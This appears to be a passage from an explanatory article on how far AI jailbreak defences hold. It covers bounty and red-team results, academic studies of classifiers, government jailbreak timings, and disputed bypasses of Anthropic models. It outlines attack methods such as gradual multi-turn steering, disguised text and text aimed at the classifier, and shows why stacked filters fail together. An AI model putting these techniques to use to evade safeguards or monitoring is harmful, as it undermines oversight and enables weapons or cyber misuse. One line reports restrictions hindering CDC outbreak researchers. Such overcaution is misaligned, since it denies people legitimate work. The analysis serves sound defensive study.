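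- The public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026, or around 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on a specific task and no universal one. Both successes involved simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.
- The private bounty had received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

Participants in the larger test attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The model was protected by the same classifier and by a probe trained on the same data but fitted to Opus 4.8. The private bounty did use Fable 5, but its 2,000 failed submissions don't rule out a fairly high success rate. If each submission independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, all 2,000 would still fail about 14% of the time.

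Participants also lacked tools that a serious attacker would have. They had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits.

In an internal test, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 as an automated attacker. It could run the target for up to 400 turns, split a task into smaller parts, and go back or start again whenever the filter blocked it.

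| Target | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, default safeguards | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default safeguards | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5% |

The 5% is the attacker's success rate after many retries, whereas the 4.4% from 2025 is the success rate of single prompts. Putting 5% into the formula for repeated attempts would therefore count the retries twice. The 5% is the more impressive result, although it comes from tests with one automated attacker that Anthropic built while improving the same classifiers. Anthropic attributes the remaining successes partly to simple tasks with legitimate uses.

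The extra safeguards cover only a few subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. On a broader set of plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5's protection against most kinds of harm therefore still comes from the model's own training.

Anthropic expects the cyber filter's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't expect the filter to be unbreakable. It plans to update the classifiers quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Each new model needs its own probe, so the tests also need repeating for each one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, describes the same division between a general version with extra safeguards and a second version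 with different ones.

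## What outside tests show, and what a second layer adds

Operators seldom rely on a single check. A request may have to get past an input classifier, the model's refusal training and an output filter, and the operator hopes that one will catch what another misses.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, an attack that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three checks miss the same attacks, the share is still 10%, because the second and third checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

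Real systems fall somewhere between. Let $c$ be the share of attacks that use a disguise none of the checks can read, and let $m$ be the share that each check misses overall. If the checks' errors on the remaining attacks are independent, the share that gets past $k$ checks is

$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^k.$$

With $m$ = 10%, this gives:

| Attacks that blind every check | Get past three checks | Get past four checks |
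|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If one attack in a hundred uses a disguise that every check misses, nearly eleven times as many attacks get through as would if the checks' errors were independent, and adding a fourth check hardly helps. An attacker who knows the disguise will use it every time, so their success rate is close to 100% in every row except the first.

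Independent checks also wrongly block more harmless text. If each check wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless text, and a flag from any of them stops the response, three independent checks block about 0.3%, while three checks that make the same mistakes block only 0.1%.

*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson on the company's layers of protection: "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." Even if that is true of nearly all jailbreaks, there could still be a serious gap, because the few exceptions account for most of what gets through. The article also reports that researchers in Italy weakened the internal safety controls of 31 AI systems with a single change of literary style. That result concerns the models' training, not output filters, but it suggests that products from different companies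 can share a weakness.

Karne's experiment with blunt and indirect requests, described earlier, allows a rough estimate of the effect. If half the requests were blunt and half indirect, Llama Guard 3 would miss about 46% of them, and the protected model would answer about 27%. About 22% would get past both, even if the failures are unrelated within each kind of wording, because both failures are concentrated in the indirect requests. If the failures were independent overall, the share would be 12%. An attacker who used only indirect requests would succeed about 45% of the time.

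### An early test in a narrow domain

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether defences would hold if a developer wanted to forbid only one thing, helping a user build a bomb. They tested Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, all long since replaced.

The researchers judged the responses themselves, because a developer could get a perfect score on an automated test by using the grader as the filter. An attack counted as successful only if the response was accurate, added details the attacker hadn't supplied, and was complete enough for a school pupil to follow. The attackers could read the classifiers' instructions and query token probabilities, which is more access than an outsider normally has.

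Without a filter, the Claude 3 and GPT-4 models resisted all 321 known jailbreaks in a fixed collection. But when the researchers adapted one prompt of their own to each model and tried it ten times, it worked 20% to 100% of the time.

They then tested six classifiers, mostly guarding GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each kind of attack, they lowered the classifier's threshold until it blocked every successful jailbreak they had found, then measured what share of ordinary requests it refused. They considered a classifier defeated if that share was above 5%.

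| Classifier | Known jailbreaks | Automated rewriting | Hand-written request | Text aimed at the classifier | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.8% | 21.7% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% | 100% |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 65.1% | 30.6% |
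| HarmBench, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | not tested |
| New classifier, GPT-4o | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The three classifiers from HarmBench, a public benchmark, read only the model's output. The others read the prompt and response together, as an exchange classifier does. Wang and colleagues designed the new one, which works through a checklist before giving its verdict. A program blocks the response if the checklist is incomplete or out of order.

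The 100% in the last row is due to a single miss among the 321 known jailbreaks. The new classifier has no adjustable threshold, so the only way to block that one was to refuse everything. It withstood an automated attack with 775 combinations of starting prompt and goal, each revised up to ten times. In an online challenge, people made more than 3,000 attempts against it and six succeeded. The researchers used those six to improve its instructions. Its result for optimised strings is less certain because, to save money, they tested a version that ran on a weaker model.

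Text aimed at the classifier defeated all five older classifiers, so stacking them would have added little protection against it. The most capable of the five did worst, perhaps because a model that is better at following instructions also follows those an attacker plants in the text. But all five caught the one jailbreak that beat the new classifier. Pairing the new classifier with any of them would have stopped every attack in the table while refusing few ordinary requests. However, the researchers didn't test such a pair, and an attacker who knew about both classifiers would look for something that fooled both.

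They also learned to leave a margin, like the factor of safety engineers use so that a bridge can hold more than its expected load. An early version that flagged only complete and obviously dangerous instructions missed some of the attacks people had found, but a version that flagged single steps caught them.

Re-encoded text could get past human judges too. Wang and colleagues point out that a judge who doesn't know the encoding might mistake a harmful response for gibberish, and that a jailbroken model couldn't be trusted to explain it. They didn't find a real example of this.

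### Adding general-purpose filters to a small model

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state what a user seems to want before answering. As an alternative to this training, they added classifiers to an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. One version used OpenAI's Moderation API on both the prompt and the response, and another used Llama Guard 3 on the two together, so both versions included an output filter.

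An attacking model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in up to three rounds of 15 attempts, using the target's earlier responses to improve later attempts. Another model scored the responses for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 88 requests when there was no filter, and still succeeded on more than half with either classifier. The OpenAI service also made the system refuse many more harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

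The attacker had up to 45 attempts at each request, so the filters may have stopped most attempts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt would be enough to succeed on half the requests. The filters are general-purpose products, and the 100 requests covered 11 kinds of harm, so some of the failures may reflect differences in policy rather than successful disguise. The result is fair evidence that adding a standard moderation service to a small model won't stop a persistent attacker, but it can't be applied to filters that developers build for one dangerous subject.

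The intent-trained models did better, even though they had no classifier. The same attack succeeded on 19% of requests for Llama, 22% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 40% for GPT-4.1 mini. A second automated attack, with up to 1,000 steps per request, succeeded on 49% for Qwen, 7% for Llama and none for GPT-4.1 mini. The two attacks had quite different success rates on the same model, so testing with only one would have been misleading.

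Yeo and colleagues suggest using a classifier's flag to make the model state the user's intent before it responds, but they leave this for future work. This might add more than a second classifier would, because the statement describes the purpose of a disguised request. When they gave statements of intent to ordinary versions of the models along with the attack prompts, far fewer attacks worked on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect on Qwen was limited.

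### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models from several developers and works with them to improve their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests starting in November 2023, says the team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier.

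In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the AI Security Institute gives jailbreak times of 10 minutes for one model and 7 hours for another, a 42-fold increase. The improvement is large, but seven hours is only a working day for an expert, and the comparison covers just two models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that protection varies between companies.

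These times are for whole systems, so they don't show whether either model had an active output filter, or how much of the gain came from filters rather than better refusal training. They also aren't directly comparable with the 27 to 100 hours that participants in Anthropic's bounties reported, because the questions, the testers and the standard for success all differed. The institute's testers may have become faster with practice, in which case the 42-fold increase understates the improvement in the safeguards.

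Davies reports that models' scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in how well they resist jailbreaks ($R^2$ = 0.097). He attributes the progress in resisting jailbreaks to engineering work on safeguards, so a developer can't expect a more capable model to be safer without that work.

### Cisco's five-turn test

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, a maker of network and security products, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, the researchers gradually steered the conversations around the restrictions in no more than five turns. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be fully protected from a persistent enough user.

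Digital Trends doesn't report whether output filters were active, though the chatbots presumably had their usual safeguards. It mentions that OpenAI runs additional checks on sensitive biology questions. The headline of Constantin's article *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) puts attack success rates as high as 88%. That number is hard to interpret without knowing which model it applies to, how many attempts it covers and how detailed a response had to be to count as a success.

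A five-turn conversation takes a few minutes, while the institute's experts needed hours. The results may not conflict, since the institute was looking for one method that works on a range of harmful requests, and Cisco may have counted single answers of little use on their own. Still, gradual conversations are a plausible weak point. In the tests described earlier, the best of Google's probes missed about a quarter of them, ten times its miss rate on known jailbreaks.

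The Journal also found that hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts who examined some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges. Claude's restrictions, meanwhile, reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak.

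### Two disputed bypasses of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, a researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report that relays an English-language security site, describes the claim. By Pliny's account, several AI agents working together combined known techniques, including disguised text, to get information about exploiting software flaws. The report found no confirmed case of anyone using Fable 5 in a real attack.

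Anthropic disputes the claim that Claude Fable 5 was jailbroken. The company says the published material doesn't show meaningful help with sophisticated cyberattacks, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. VPN Central found no confirmation of a universal jailbreak.

Fable 5 has an output filter for cyberattacks by default, so this claim, unlike Cisco's, concerns a system whose filter is publicly documented. Whether the filter failed depends on what the responses contained. Part of the claim concerns answers that are useful only when combined, and a filter that judges each answer separately could correctly pass them all. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes such disputes to different definitions of a jailbreak, without assuming bad faith on either side. Without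 an independent assessment of the output, the claim is weak evidence about how often the filter fails.

A separate bypass had larger consequences. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government seemed to have learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. According to Anthropic, outside testers, including the UK institute and the US government, had spent thousands of hours helping to attack the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

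The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that researchers at Amazon found the bypass. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), describes the method as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

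If that description is accurate, the problem was mainly policy. Programmers make the same request every day, and an attacker can use the answer too, so even a filter that decodes every text correctly needs a rule for such cases. Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless. For Fable 5, it also blocks some of the ambiguous uses as a safety margin, like the factor of safety in the narrow-domain study.

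According to The Decoder, many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This suggests that the bypass gave an attacker little that wasn't already available. The same method might still have done harm on a harder target, where Fable 5's greater ability could have mattered.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after about two weeks. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests in everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic's 99% figure is for a technique the company already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones.

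Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* argues that the industry needs a common standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The company has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Such a standard would have helped in both disputes, because the parties disagreed more about how dangerous the model's output was than about what the model had written.

### Which subjects have strong filters

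Developers have put most of their effort into a few subjects. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, describes significant progress against biological misuse but uneven improvement elsewhere. Davies puts the time to find a jailbreak at about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Someone who tested only biology questions could therefore get a far better impression of a system than someone who tested fraud or harassment.

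Anthropic's published filters follow the same pattern. They mainly cover weapons and cyberattacks, and leave most other subjects to the guarded model's training and ordinary moderation.

Defenses against misinformation appear to be among the weaker ones. The Spokesman-Review article describes a 2025 test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their misinformation prompts succeeded every time against models from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time against models from Google and OpenAI. The article doesn't mention whether output filters were active. Developers probably left these defenses weaker partly on purpose, because a false news story does less damage than a biological weapon, and a strict filter on political writing would block many legitimate users.

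Open-weight models are another exception, whatever the subject, because anyone can run them without the operator's filter. Davies reports that they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

### A layer that watches users

The best candidate for a second layer uses different information from the first. Account monitoring, for example, can detect repeated flags, unusual volumes of requests or attempts to reach other organisations' computers. According to the Spokesman-Review article, Anthropic discovered through this kind of monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

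For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks its filters missed. It acknowledges that this hurts its relations with customers.

Monitoring usually acts after the user has received at least one answer. Suppose it has a 10% chance of noticing any one harmful session, independently of the others. A user who needs one answer goes unnoticed 90% of the time, while a user who needs twenty sessions goes unnoticed about 12% of the time. Monitoring therefore helps most against long projects, which also give a filter the most chances to fail. The 12% figure assumes the operator can connect the sessions. Experts quoted in the article also say that companies have an enormous amount of activity to watch and are reluctant to ban legitimate customers.
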